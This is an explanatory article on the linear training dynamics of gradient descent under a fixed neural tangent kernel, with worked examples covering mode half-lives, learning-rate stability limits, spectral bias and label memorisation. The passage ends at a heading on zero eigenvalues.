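# Linear equations of training dynamics and the decay of the initial function

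## How can training be written as a linear equation for the model's outputs?

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions come close to known answers. The theory of training dynamics describes how fast each prediction moves and how much of the result comes from the data rather than from the model's starting state. For most models, nobody has a formula for how the predictions change during training. One exists for gradient descent on squared error when the model's response to parameter changes stays fixed, because the predictions then obey a linear equation. A cup of coffee cooling in a room obeys the simplest equation of this kind. Its temperature changes at a rate proportional to the gap between the coffee's temperature and the room's. In training, the predictions correspond to the coffee's temperature and the known answers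 to the room's. The algebra is as old as least-squares fitting, but it became a central tool in the theory of neural networks after 2018, when researchers proved that very wide networks nearly satisfy the same equation.

### Model, loss and gradient descent

A model is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that turns an input $x$, such as an image or a list of measurements, into a number called the prediction. Its parameters $\theta$ are $p$ adjustable numbers. A training set consists of $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each with a label $y_i$, the answer the model should give. Training starts from parameter values $\theta_0$, which are usually random. The initial function $f_0(x) = f(x;\theta_0)$ is the function the model computes with these values, before training on any data.

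A vector is a list of numbers. Stacking the labels gives a vector $y$, and stacking the model's predictions on the $n$ training inputs gives a vector $u$, the training outputs. Their difference $u-y$ is the residual, which holds one error per example. The squared loss condenses the residual into a single number:

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\big)^2=\tfrac12\|u-y\|^2 .$$

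Gradient descent lowers this number step by step. The gradient $\nabla L$ is a vector whose entries are the slopes of the loss when only one parameter changes. Each step moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient, $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that scales the step.

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying a vector by a matrix produces a new vector whose entries are weighted sums of the old ones. An eigenvector of a square matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue. The matrices in this subject are symmetric, and a symmetric $n\times n$ matrix has $n$ mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, so any list of $n$ predictions splits into $n$ pieces, one along each eigenvector.

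### One gradient step, in terms of predictions

Take a model that is linear in its parameters:

$$f(x;\theta)=\phi_1(x)\,\theta_1+\dots+\phi_p(x)\,\theta_p .$$

The features $\phi_j$ are fixed functions of the input and can be nonlinear, such as $x^2$ or $\sin x$. A neural network is a model of this kind if its hidden layer is frozen at random values and only the last layer trains. If $\Phi$ is the matrix of features of the training inputs, with one row per example and one column per parameter, then the training outputs are $u=\Phi\theta$.

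The slope of the loss with respect to $\theta_j$ adds up, over the examples, the error on each example times the $j$-th feature of that example. In matrix form $\nabla L=\Phi^\top(u-y)$, where $\Phi^\top$ is $\Phi$ with rows and columns swapped, and a gradient step reads

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\Phi^\top(u_k-y).$$

The decisive move, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, presents as the skeleton of the neural network theory, is to multiply both sides by $\Phi$. The left side becomes $u_{k+1}$ and the first term on the right becomes $u_k$:

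$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\eta\,\Phi\Phi^\top(u_k-y).$$

No parameter appears any more. Whether the model has three parameters or three billion, its training outputs follow a rule that involves only the outputs themselves, the labels, and one $n\times n$ matrix, $K=\Phi\Phi^\top$. This is the kernel matrix. Its entry $K_{ij}$ is the sum of products of the features of $x_i$ and $x_j$, and it measures how much a gradient step on one of the two inputs changes the prediction on the other. Collecting the terms in $u_k$ gives the recurrence

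$$u_{k+1}=(I-\eta K)\,u_k+\eta K y ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

The first term, the homogeneous part, transforms the current outputs and is all that remains if every label is zero. The second term, $\eta Ky$, is the driving term, which makes the linear equation inhomogeneous. It is the same at every step, does not depend on the outputs, and is the only term through which the labels enter training. Subtracting $y$ from both sides removes the driving term and gives $u_{k+1}-y=(I-\eta K)(u_k-y)$ for the residual. This form is often easier to work with, but it no longer shows the contributions of the initial outputs and the labels separately.

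A case small enough to do by hand has two training inputs and three parameters, with $f(x_1)=\theta_1+\theta_2$ and $f(x_2)=\theta_2+\theta_3$. The middle parameter serves both inputs, and the kernel matrix is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the labels be $y=(3,1)$, the starting outputs $u_0=(1,1)$ and the learning rate $0.1$. The homogeneous part contributes $(0.7,\,0.7)$ to the next outputs and the driving term contributes $(0.7,\,0.5)$, so $u_1=(1.4,\,1.2)$. The second prediction was already correct, but it rose to $1.2$ because gradient descent increased the shared parameter $\theta_2$ to raise the first prediction. The off-diagonal 1 in $K$ represents this effect of one example on the other's prediction.

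The eigenvectors of this matrix are $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 3, and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 1. The starting residual is $(-2,0)=-(1,1)-(1,-1)$. One step multiplies the component along $(1,1)$ by $1-0.1\cdot3=0.7$ and the component along $(1,-1)$ by $1-0.1\cdot1=0.9$, which gives $(-1.6,\,0.2)$, the same residual as before. Each eigenvector of $K$ is therefore a mode of training, a pattern of predictions that evolves independently of the others at a speed set by its eigenvalue $\kappa$. Repeating these multiplications at every step gives the exact solution.

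For many purposes a differential equation is more convenient than a recurrence. Count time $t$ in steps, so that $u_{k+1}-u_k$ is the change over one unit of time. If $\eta$ times the largest eigenvalue of $K$ is far below 1, the right-hand side $-\eta K(u_k-y)$ hardly differs between one step and the next, and it can serve as a continuous rate of change:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-\eta K\,(u-y).$$

This limit of very small steps is called gradient flow. Zhao stresses that it is an idealisation of gradient descent, not a different training principle. The same eigenvalues govern both, but statements about finite steps need an extra condition on the size of $\eta$.

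### Neural networks and the tangent kernel

In a neural network the parameters multiply one another and pass through nonlinear functions, so there is no fixed feature matrix. An equation of the same shape holds anyway. Let $\nabla f(x;\theta)$ be the vector of slopes of the prediction on $x$, one per parameter. Under gradient flow the parameters move according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\big)\,\nabla f(x_i;\theta),$$

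and by the chain rule the prediction on any input $x$ changes at the rate $\nabla f(x;\theta)\cdot d\theta/dt$. Putting the two together,

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x;\theta_t)=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_t(x,x_i)\big(f(x_i;\theta_t)-y_i\big),\qquad K_t(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_t).$$

The function $K_t$, called the tangent kernel, is large when two inputs produce similar slopes, so a parameter change that moves one prediction also moves the other. On the training inputs, the equation becomes $du/dt=-\eta K_t(u-y)$. For a model linear in its parameters, the slopes are the features, and $K_t$ is the matrix $K$ from before.

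This derivation is exact if the steps are infinitely small and the network has well-defined slopes. The equation differs from the linear model's only in the subscript $t$, which shows that the kernel may change during training. It may change because the slopes depend on the parameters, and training changes the parameters. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) points out that the equation for the outputs is then incomplete, because the outputs alone do not determine the kernel. Predicting how $u$ will change next still requires keeping track of every parameter.

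The equation for the outputs has constant coefficients only if the kernel $K_t$ stays constant during training, and this can fail even in a network with two parameters. Let $f(x;a,b)=abx$, with a single training input $x=1$, label 3, and starting values $a=b=1$. Initially the prediction is $u=ab=1$ and the kernel is $a^2+b^2=2$. By symmetry $a$ and $b$ stay equal throughout training, so the kernel always equals $2u$ and the equation becomes $du/dt=-2\eta\,u(u-3)$, which is not linear in $u$. As the prediction rises from 1 toward 3, the kernel rises from 2 toward 6, so treating it as constant at 2 underestimates how fast the prediction approaches the label.

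### Why very wide networks come close

The tangent kernel is hard to work with because it depends on every parameter, changes during training, and inherits the randomness of the starting values. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists these difficulties before describing the limit that removes them, in which the number of units per hidden layer (the width) goes to infinity. In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied this limit for fully connected networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. They proved that the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed value that doesn't depend on the random draw, and that it stays at that value over any fixed training period. For squared loss, the network function therefore obeys the linear differential equation derived above for models linear in their parameters.

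The reason is that many parameters share the work. Widen the two-parameter network to $m$ units:

$$f(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_ib_i ,$$

with every $a_i$ and $b_i$ starting at $+1$ or $-1$. Choose the signs so that the prediction on $x=1$ again starts at 1. The kernel, now $\frac1m\sum(a_i^2+b_i^2)$, again starts at 2, and the label is again 3. Differentiating the kernel along the gradient flow and dividing by $du/dt$ gives an exact relation between kernel and prediction:

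$$K_t^2=K_0^2+\frac4m\left(u_t^2-u_0^2\right).$$

| Units $m$ | Change in each parameter by the end | Kernel at the start | Kernel when the prediction reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | about 10% | 2 | 2.08 |
| 10,000 | about 1% | 2 | 2.0008 |

The prediction changes by the same amount in all three rows. The network with 10,000 units has 20,000 parameters, and a shift of one per cent in each is enough because all the shifts change the output in the same direction. The parameters stay so close to their starting values that the slopes, and therefore the kernel, barely change. Jacot and colleagues note the same effect inside deep networks, where each hidden unit changes less as width grows but the combined change does not shrink.

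Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, extended the result from the kernel to the network itself. They replaced the network by its first-order expansion around the starting parameters,

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x)=f_0(x)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

which is a linear model whose features are the initial slopes, with the initial function added on as a constant. It remains as nonlinear in the input $x$ as the network was. Their theorem covers gradient descent with finite steps, for learning rates below a threshold that depends on the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel, and it requires the smallest to be positive. With probability close to 1 over the random start, the gap between the network's predictions and those of $f^{\text{lin}}$ stays below a constant divided by the square root of the width for the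 whole of training, and so does the change in the tangent kernel. The kernel changes that Lee and colleagues measured were smaller, closer to one over the width, which is also the rate in the table.

Proofs of this kind have to avoid circular reasoning. A stable kernel makes the loss fall quickly, which keeps the parameters near their initial values, which in turn keeps the kernel stable. Zhao describes the standard solution, which is to assume the kernel is stable up to some time and derive a bound on parameter movement that is tighter than the assumption requires. The stable period must then extend past that time, and repeating the argument extends it through all of training.

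The linear equation is accurate when the starting residual, times the curvature of the outputs in the parameters, is small compared with the squared size of the slopes. *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel*, an explanatory post from 2019, derives this condition informally. Large width is one way to satisfy it, and in the example above the ratio is exactly $1/\sqrt m$. Multiplying a model's output by a large constant also makes the ratio small, provided the outputs start at zero, and this works even for smooth models that are not neural networks. Researchers call training that meets this condition lazy training, or the kernel regime.

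Early proofs that the linear equation approximates training assumed very wide networks. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) shows that when only the first layer of a two-layer network is trained, starting from very small random weights, the outputs stay close to a sequence that starts at zero and obeys $\tilde u_{k+1}=\tilde u_k-\eta K(\tilde u_k-y)$ with a fixed $K$. The theorem assumes a width that grows with the seventh power of the number of examples. For a thousand examples, that is about $10^{21}$ units before the other factors. This condition is sufficient but probably very loose, so it gives little indication of where the equation stops working in practice.

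The equation holds exactly for stretches of training in at least one kind of network of ordinary width. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal and output zero otherwise. They froze all the weights and trained only the biases, the constants added to each unit's signal. The tangent kernel of two inputs is then proportional to the number of units active on both, which changes only when a unit switches on or off. Between switches, the linear equation with constant coefficients is exact at any width, so training is a sequence of such periods, each with its own matrix. Over a fixed training period, the number of switches per input grows at most like $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units. The share of units that switch and the resulting change in the kernel therefore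 shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt m$.

If the slopes never change, the kernel stays fixed, but the network never develops new internal features in response to the data. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) name this as the main conceptual limitation of the theory. Practical networks often operate far from the kernel regime, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). For these networks, the linear equation is a reference case, and its accuracy has to be measured.

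### Summed and averaged losses

The same equation appears in the literature with different constants. The loss defined above is a sum over the examples. Jacot and colleagues take the average instead, as do the *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, and the equation then reads

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-\frac{\eta}{n}K(u-y).$$

A learning rate of $\eta$ with the averaged loss is the same as $\eta/n$ with the summed loss. With $n = 50{,}000$ training images, a rate of 1 for the averaged loss equals a rate of 0.00002 for the summed loss. Lee and colleagues use both in one paper, the sum in their equations and the average in their plots. Zhao leaves $\eta$ out of the differential equations, as do Chaudhari and Moura, which amounts to measuring time in units of $1/\eta$ steps.

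The choice between the summed and averaged loss matters most when the amount of data changes. If every example appears twice in the training set, the nonzero eigenvalues of $K$ double. With the summed loss, each mode moves twice as fast and the largest safe learning rate halves. The averaged loss divides by $2n$ instead of $n$, which cancels the doubling.

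## What is the solution, and how fast does the initial function fade?

With a fixed kernel, the linear equation for the training outputs has an exact solution. As Lee and colleagues point out for linearised networks, we can use the kernel matrix, the initial outputs and the labels to compute the predictions after a thousand steps without training. The solution has the same form as the temperature of the cooling cup of coffee. That temperature is a weighted average of the coffee's starting temperature and the room's, and the weight on the starting temperature shrinks exponentially. In training, the initial outputs $u_0$ replace the starting temperature, the labels $y$ replace the room's, and the weights become matrices.

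### Solving the differential equation

Moving the term with $u$ to the left side of the gradient-flow equation gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}+\eta K u=\eta K y .$$

The standard tool for such an equation is an integrating factor, a quantity that turns the left side into the derivative of a single product when it multiplies both sides. Here it is the matrix exponential $e^{\eta Kt}$. For a symmetric $K$ this matrix has the same eigenvectors as $K$, and its eigenvalues are $e^{\eta\kappa t}$, one for each eigenvalue $\kappa$ of $K$. It differentiates like the ordinary exponential, with $\eta K$ coming down as a factor. The product rule then gives

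$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\eta Kt}u\right)=e^{\eta Kt}\,\eta K\,y=\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\eta Kt}y\right),$$

where the last step uses the fact that the labels do not change. Integrating from $0$ to $t$ gives $e^{\eta Kt}u_t-u_0=(e^{\eta Kt}-I)\,y$, and multiplying by $e^{-\eta Kt}$ isolates the outputs:

$$u_t=e^{-\eta Kt}\,u_0+\left(I-e^{-\eta Kt}\right)y .$$

*Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) and *Analytic expressions for the output evolution of a deep neural network* (Borovykh, 2019) give the same formula for the averaged loss.

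### Solving the recurrence

For finite steps, write $A=I-\eta K$, so that each step reads $u_{k+1}=Au_k+\eta Ky$. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

$$u_1=Au_0+\eta Ky,\qquad u_2=A^2u_0+(I+A)\,\eta Ky,$$

and after $k$ steps

$$u_k=A^ku_0+\left(I+A+\dots+A^{k-1}\right)\eta Ky .$$

The bracket is a geometric sum. Multiplying it by $I-A$ cancels every power except the lowest and the highest and leaves $I-A^k$. But $I-A$ is exactly $\eta K$, the matrix that already stands behind the bracket. No division by $K$ is necessary, so the result holds even if some eigenvalues of $K$ are zero:

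$$u_k=(I-\eta K)^k\,u_0+\left(I-(I-\eta K)^k\right)y .$$

The derivation is worth repeating because Lee and colleagues make an error in the discrete case. They write that their formulas for finite steps follow from those for gradient flow by replacing $e^{-\eta Kt}$ with $1-(1-\eta K)^k$, but the correct replacement is $(I-\eta K)^k$. Their expression is the weight on the labels, and using it in place of the exponential would make the outputs equal to the labels at step 0, before any training. *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (Cheng, Chen and Lin, 2026) gives the same two factors as the corrected version, an exponential for gradient flow and a power of one minus the learning rate times the eigenvalue for gradient descent.

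### Weights that add up to the identity

In both formulas, the matrix in front of $y$ is the identity minus the matrix in front of $u_0$. Whatever weight the initial function loses, the labels gain. An equivalent way to write the solution, which *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* uses, is the labels plus a shrinking copy of the initial residual:

$$u_t=y+e^{-\eta Kt}(u_0-y).$$

If the initial outputs match the labels, training changes nothing. If the model initially outputs zero everywhere, as Cheng and colleagues assume, the initial function's term is zero and only the label term remains.

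When the kernel changes during gradient flow, the weights on $u_0$ and $y$ still sum to the identity. The residual's rate of change is linear in the residual at every moment, so the residual at time $t$ is always some matrix $P_t$ times the initial residual. This gives $u_t=P_tu_0+(I-P_t)y$. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, build their analysis of networks with a moving kernel on a matrix of this kind, which they call a propagator. With a fixed kernel, $P_t$ is $e^{-\eta Kt}$ and is known in advance. With a moving kernel, $P_t$ depends on the path training takes, which depends on the labels, so $u_t$ still splits into two contributions, but they can no longer be predicted in advance.

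### Modes and half-lives

Along one eigenvector of $K$ the matrices reduce to ordinary numbers. Let $a_t$ be the component of the training outputs along a mode with eigenvalue $\kappa$, and let $b$ be the component of the labels along the same mode. Then

$$a_t=e^{-\eta\kappa t}\,a_0+\left(1-e^{-\eta\kappa t}\right)b .$$

This is the formula for the coffee, with $\eta\kappa$ as the cooling rate. The initial function's share halves whenever $\eta\kappa t$ grows by $\ln 2\approx0.693$, so each mode has a half-life of

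$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\eta\kappa}$$

steps. The half-life does not depend on the labels or on how wrong the model was at the start. After ten half-lives less than a thousandth of the initial component is left. A mode with eigenvalue zero has an infinite half-life, and the initial outputs stay in it forever, which matters for the question of whether training fits every label.

Because the modes are perpendicular, their errors add up in the loss without cross terms. With $r_j$ for the component of the initial residual along the $j$-th eigenvector, scaled to length 1,

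$$L_t=\tfrac12\sum_{j}e^{-2\eta\kappa_jt}\,r_j^2 .$$

Each term of the loss shrinks at twice the rate of the corresponding part of the residual because the loss squares the residual. Replacing every eigenvalue with the smallest one, $\kappa_{\min}$, gives the bound that Zhao states as a theorem. The length of the residual is at most $e^{-\eta\kappa_{\min}t}$ times its initial value, and the loss is at most $e^{-2\eta\kappa_{\min}t}$ times its initial value. A tutorial by RBC Borealis prints this inequality reversed, although the text beside it treats the expression as an upper bound.

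The bound is a worst case. How fast the loss falls depends on how the initial residual is distributed across the modes. If nearly all of it lies along modes with large eigenvalues, the loss gets close to zero long before the residual along the slowest mode has decayed much. A residual spread evenly over all modes, as with randomly assigned labels, takes much longer to shrink.

### Finite steps and the stability limit

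Gradient descent with a finite learning rate multiplies a mode's error by $1-\eta\kappa$ at each step, while gradient flow would multiply it by $e^{-\eta\kappa}$ over the same time. The two factors nearly agree when $\eta\kappa$ is small, and the gap between them widens as $\eta\kappa$ grows. When $\eta\kappa$ exceeds 1, the gradient descent factor is negative, so the error changes sign at each step, which never happens under gradient flow.

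| $\eta\kappa$ | Factor per step | Behaviour of the mode's error | Size after 10 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | shrinks smoothly | 0.349 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | shrinks smoothly | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0 | vanishes in one step | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | changes sign at each step and shrinks | 0.001 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | changes sign at each step and shrinks | 0.349 |
| 2 | −1 | changes sign at each step, same size | 1 |
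| 2.1 | −1.1 | changes sign at each step and grows | 2.59 |

In the rows with a negative factor, each step overshoots the label component. The weights on the initial function and on the labels still add up to 1, but they can't be read as shares because one of them can be negative. At $\eta\kappa=1.5$, for example, the weights after one step are $-0.5$ on the initial component and $1.5$ on the label component.

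All modes share one learning rate, so training converges only if $\eta<2/\kappa_{\max}$, where $\kappa_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. With the averaged loss, the limit is $n$ times higher. For the matrix from the two-example case of the previous section, with eigenvalues 3 and 1, the limit is $\eta=0.667$. Suppose the initial outputs are $(1,0)$, the labels are $(0,2)$, and the learning rate is 0.7, just above the limit. The loss falls from 2.5 to about 0.5 in the first step, but the error along $(1,1)$ grows by 10% at every step, and after 50 steps both predictions are wrong by about 59. Gradient flow with the same numbers would have converged almost completely within the equivalent of ten steps. Real networks can sometimes train beyond the limit because their kernel changes in response.

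Theorists often assume a learning rate well below the limit $2/\kappa_{\max}$. Cheng and colleagues require the product of the learning rate and each eigenvalue to be below one half, so that every mode decays smoothly, and they describe this as a technical assumption for their proofs. Lee and colleagues' theorem on wide networks uses the threshold $2/(\kappa_{\min}+\kappa_{\max})$, which is somewhat lower than the limit. At this learning rate, the modes with the largest and smallest eigenvalues shrink by the same factor at each step, but the mode with the largest eigenvalue also flips sign. For the matrix with eigenvalues 3 and 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the factors per step are $-0.5$ and $0.5$.

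### Two examples followed for fifty steps

Take the same kernel matrix, initial outputs and labels with a safe learning rate:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \eta=0.1,\qquad u_0=(1,0),\qquad y=(0,2).$$

In terms of the modes, $u_0=\tfrac12(1,1)+\tfrac12(1,-1)$ and $y=(1,1)-(1,-1)$. After ten steps, the weight on the initial function is $0.7^{10}=0.028$ in the mode $(1,1)$ and $0.9^{10}=0.349$ in the mode $(1,-1)$. The component of the outputs along $(1,1)$ is therefore

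$$0.028\cdot0.5+0.972\cdot1=0.986,$$

and the component along $(1,-1)$ is

$$0.349\cdot0.5+0.651\cdot(-1)=-0.477 .$$

Adding the two patterns gives the predictions, $0.986-0.477=0.51$ on the first input and $0.986+0.477=1.46$ on the second. Repeating the calculation with $u_0$ alone gives the initial function's contribution, and repeating it with $y$ alone gives the labels' contribution.

| Step | Outputs | From the initial function | From the labels |
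|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1.00, 0.30) | (0.80, −0.10) | (0.20, 0.40) |
| 5 | (0.80, 1.03) | (0.38, −0.21) | (0.42, 1.24) |
| 10 | (0.51, 1.46) | (0.19, −0.16) | (0.32, 1.62) |
| 20 | (0.18, 1.82) | (0.06, −0.06) | (0.12, 1.88) |
| 50 | (0.01, 1.99) | (0.003, −0.003) | (0.005, 1.995) |

The initial function gave 0 on the second input, but at step 5 it contributes $-0.21$ to the prediction there. As gradient descent removes the excess on the first input, it also lowers the second prediction through the shared parameter. The remnant of the initial function shrinks in every mode from the first step on, but it can temporarily grow on a single input.

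The labels cross over in the same way. The first input has the label 0, and still the labels contribute 0.32 to its prediction at step 10, all of it from the other example. The weight matrices at that step make this explicit:

$$(I-\eta K)^{10}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.188&-0.160\\-0.160&0.188\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-(I-\eta K)^{10}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.812&0.160\\0.160&0.812\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries add up to 1 and the off-diagonal entries cancel. At step 10, each prediction is 0.812 times its own label plus 0.160 times the other label, plus 0.188 times its own initial output minus 0.160 times the other initial output. Because one weight is negative, the prediction on each example is not a true average of initial outputs and labels, although it is one in each mode, where the weights are between 0 and 1.

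After the same ten units of time, gradient flow has weights $e^{-3}=0.050$ and $e^{-1}=0.368$ and outputs $(0.53,\,1.42)$. It lags behind gradient descent in both modes because $1-\eta\kappa$ is below $e^{-\eta\kappa}$. Its half-lives are 2.3 and 6.9 steps, compared with 1.9 and 6.6 for gradient descent. The relative error is larger in the fast mode, but that mode has almost fully decayed, so the outputs agree to within 0.04.

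### How many steps the slowest mode needs

The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate and the smallest sets the pace, so the time to converge depends on their ratio $c=\kappa_{\max}/\kappa_{\min}$, the condition number of the kernel matrix. Choose $\eta=1/\kappa_{\max}$, the highest rate at which no mode changes sign. The slowest mode then keeps a fraction $1-1/c$ of its error at each step. Bringing it down to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its initial size takes

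$$k=\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{-\ln(1-1/c)}\approx c\,\ln\frac1\varepsilon$$

steps. The approximation uses $-\ln(1-x)\approx x$ for small $x$ and slightly overestimates the count. For the matrix with eigenvalues 3 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$ the exact count is 12 steps and the estimate 13.8. With a condition number of a million, the same accuracy takes about 4.6 million steps.

The Distill article *Why Momentum Really Works* derives the best single learning rate for gradient descent on a quadratic loss, which is again $2/(\kappa_{\min}+\kappa_{\max})$. The slowest factor becomes $(c-1)/(c+1)$, close to $1-2/c$, which halves the number of steps but leaves it proportional to $c$. Setting this rate requires knowing both the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The mode with the largest eigenvalue now overshoots at every step and converges only as fast as the mode with the smallest.

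So training can become much faster only if the kernel changes, and the design of the network can change it. Most open large language models use gated linear units, layers that multiply each hidden signal by a second, learned linear signal. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the tangent kernels of two-layer networks with and without such gates, and found that the gate multiplies each kernel entry $K_{ij}$, approximately, by the inner product of the inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ divided by their dimension $d$. For random inputs with many dimensions, that factor is near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere, so the diagonal entries barely change, the others shrink, and the eigenvalues move closer together. If the factor were 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, the matrix with eigenvalues 3 and 1 would turn into one with eigenvalues 2.5 and 1.5, and the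 condition number would fall from 3 to 1.7. For $n$ Gaussian inputs with $n > d$, Lyu and colleagues derive condition numbers of order $n/d$ without the gate and $n/d^2$ with it.

The theory covers wide two-layer networks, but Lyu and colleagues also report that gates improve conditioning on real datasets. Because the gate lowers the largest eigenvalue but not the smallest, an ungated network trained at the same learning rate should be ahead early, while the top modes dominate the loss, and fall behind later. Lyu and colleagues do observe that the two loss curves cross. In their experiments on image models and the language model GPT-2, gates sped up training but left the gap between training loss and loss on new data about the same.

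Depth can have the opposite effect on the spectrum. Hayou and colleagues proved that, for the usual random starting values, the tangent kernel of a very wide network converges exponentially with depth to a constant that is the same for every pair of inputs. The resulting matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, with eigenvector $(1,1,\dots,1)$, so training could shift all predictions together but could not learn to distinguish inputs. Special starting values, known as the edge of chaos, slow this convergence. In tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the linearised network with 30 layers learned only from these special values. With 300 layers it stayed at about 10% accuracy, which is chance, from any starting values. The ordinary network, trained by stochastic gradient descent, still learned at 300 layers from the special values, so its kernel must have changed during training.

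### Which patterns come first

If $\eta$ is at most $1/\kappa_{\max}$, modes with larger eigenvalues always learn faster. After $t$ steps, the modes with $\eta\kappa t$ far above 1 have reached their labels, and those with $\eta\kappa t$ far below 1 still match the initial function. The eigenvalue threshold between the two groups is about $1/(\eta t)$, which falls as $t$ grows. Researchers call this preference for large eigenvalues spectral bias. At higher learning rates, this order fails for the largest eigenvalues. A mode with $\eta\kappa=1.9$ needs as many steps as one with $\eta\kappa=0.1$, and the fastest modes are those near $\eta\kappa=1$.

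The order in which the modes decay explains why a loss curve is typically steep at first and then nearly flat. Take three modes with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, equal initial errors and a learning rate of 1. The first step removes the top mode and cuts the loss by 40%. After 10 steps, 31% of the loss is left. After 100 steps, 4% is left, almost all of it from the slowest mode, which needs 458 steps to lose 99% of its error. That mode decays at the same rate throughout, so training has not stalled when the curve looks flat.

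Which patterns have large eigenvalues depends on the data. Suppose $m$ training examples are so similar that the kernel has the same value $k$ between any two of them. When the model makes the same error on all of them, each example contributes equally to the change in every prediction in the group, so the pattern that raises all $m$ predictions together has eigenvalue $mk$. Large groups of similar examples therefore dominate the early steps, whether or not the model should learn what they have in common.

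A recent application concerns shortcut features, which are properties that correlate with the correct label in the training data but not in general. In the image collection Waterbirds, for example, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water, so a network that looks at the background does well in training but fails on a duck in a forest. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) derives the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) for a linear network and clustered data. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another, the direction of a cluster has an eigenvalue equal to its share of the data times the squared length of its centre, plus the average variance within clusters. With centres of length 1 and a variance of 0.1, a cluster with 95% of the data has an eigenvalue of 1.05 and one with 5% has 0.15, so the network fits the direction of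 the large cluster seven times as fast. Without any variance, it would fit that direction 19 times as fast.

Lim and colleagues then looked for the same ordering in practical networks. They defined the availability of a set of labels as its alignment with the top eigenvectors of the tangent kernel. On a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, the shortcut labels for Waterbirds and the face dataset CelebA had higher availability than the true labels. In a version of MNIST where a small corner patch goes along with one of the classes, availability rose as they enlarged the patch from 1 to 49 pixels. The evidence from real photographs is limited because they identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions on test images. The agreement between those predictions and the labels is therefore not independent evidence, though the labels' higher availability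 is a separate measurement. Lim and colleagues also concede that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. Speed is only part of their explanation, since a shortcut that was merely learned early would lose its advantage once the network learned the slower modes. They attribute its lasting influence to the variance within clusters.

Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from corrupted training images, learn global features of those images before they start to copy them, because the two depend on modes that decay at different speeds. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, studied the kernel matrix for $n$ training images with $d$ pixel values each, where every image appears with several different draws of noise, and found two well-separated groups of eigenvalues. The large ones belong to global features. The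 smallest belong to patterns specific to the noise on single training images, and fitting these leads the model to reproduce its training set. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the eigenvalues and half-lives of the two groups differ by a factor of order $n/d$. A larger training set therefore delays the copying but leaves the time for learning the global features roughly unchanged.

These formulas assume a fixed kernel and a start from zero, but Urfin and colleagues also studied networks outside that regime. They still found the two groups of eigenvalues in image-generating networks of ordinary width, whose internal features change during training. A penalty aimed at the small eigenvalues suppressed the copying.

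## Does training end with every label memorised, even the wrong ones?

With a fixed kernel it does, provided that every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is positive. The weight $e^{-\eta\kappa t}$ on the initial function then falls to zero in all $n$ modes, and the training outputs tend to the labels:

$$u_t\;\longrightarrow\; y\qquad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

The argument uses no property of the labels, so the training outputs converge to them from any initial function, whether the labels are correct, wrong or random. Gradient descent has the same limit if the learning rate stays below $2/\kappa_{\max}$.

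On the training inputs, the network loses its initial function and memorises the labels in a single process, so changing the learning rate speeds up or slows down both. Separating the two requires changing the equation. For example, a penalty on the parameters keeps the outputs from ever reaching the labels exactly.

### When an eigenvalue is zero

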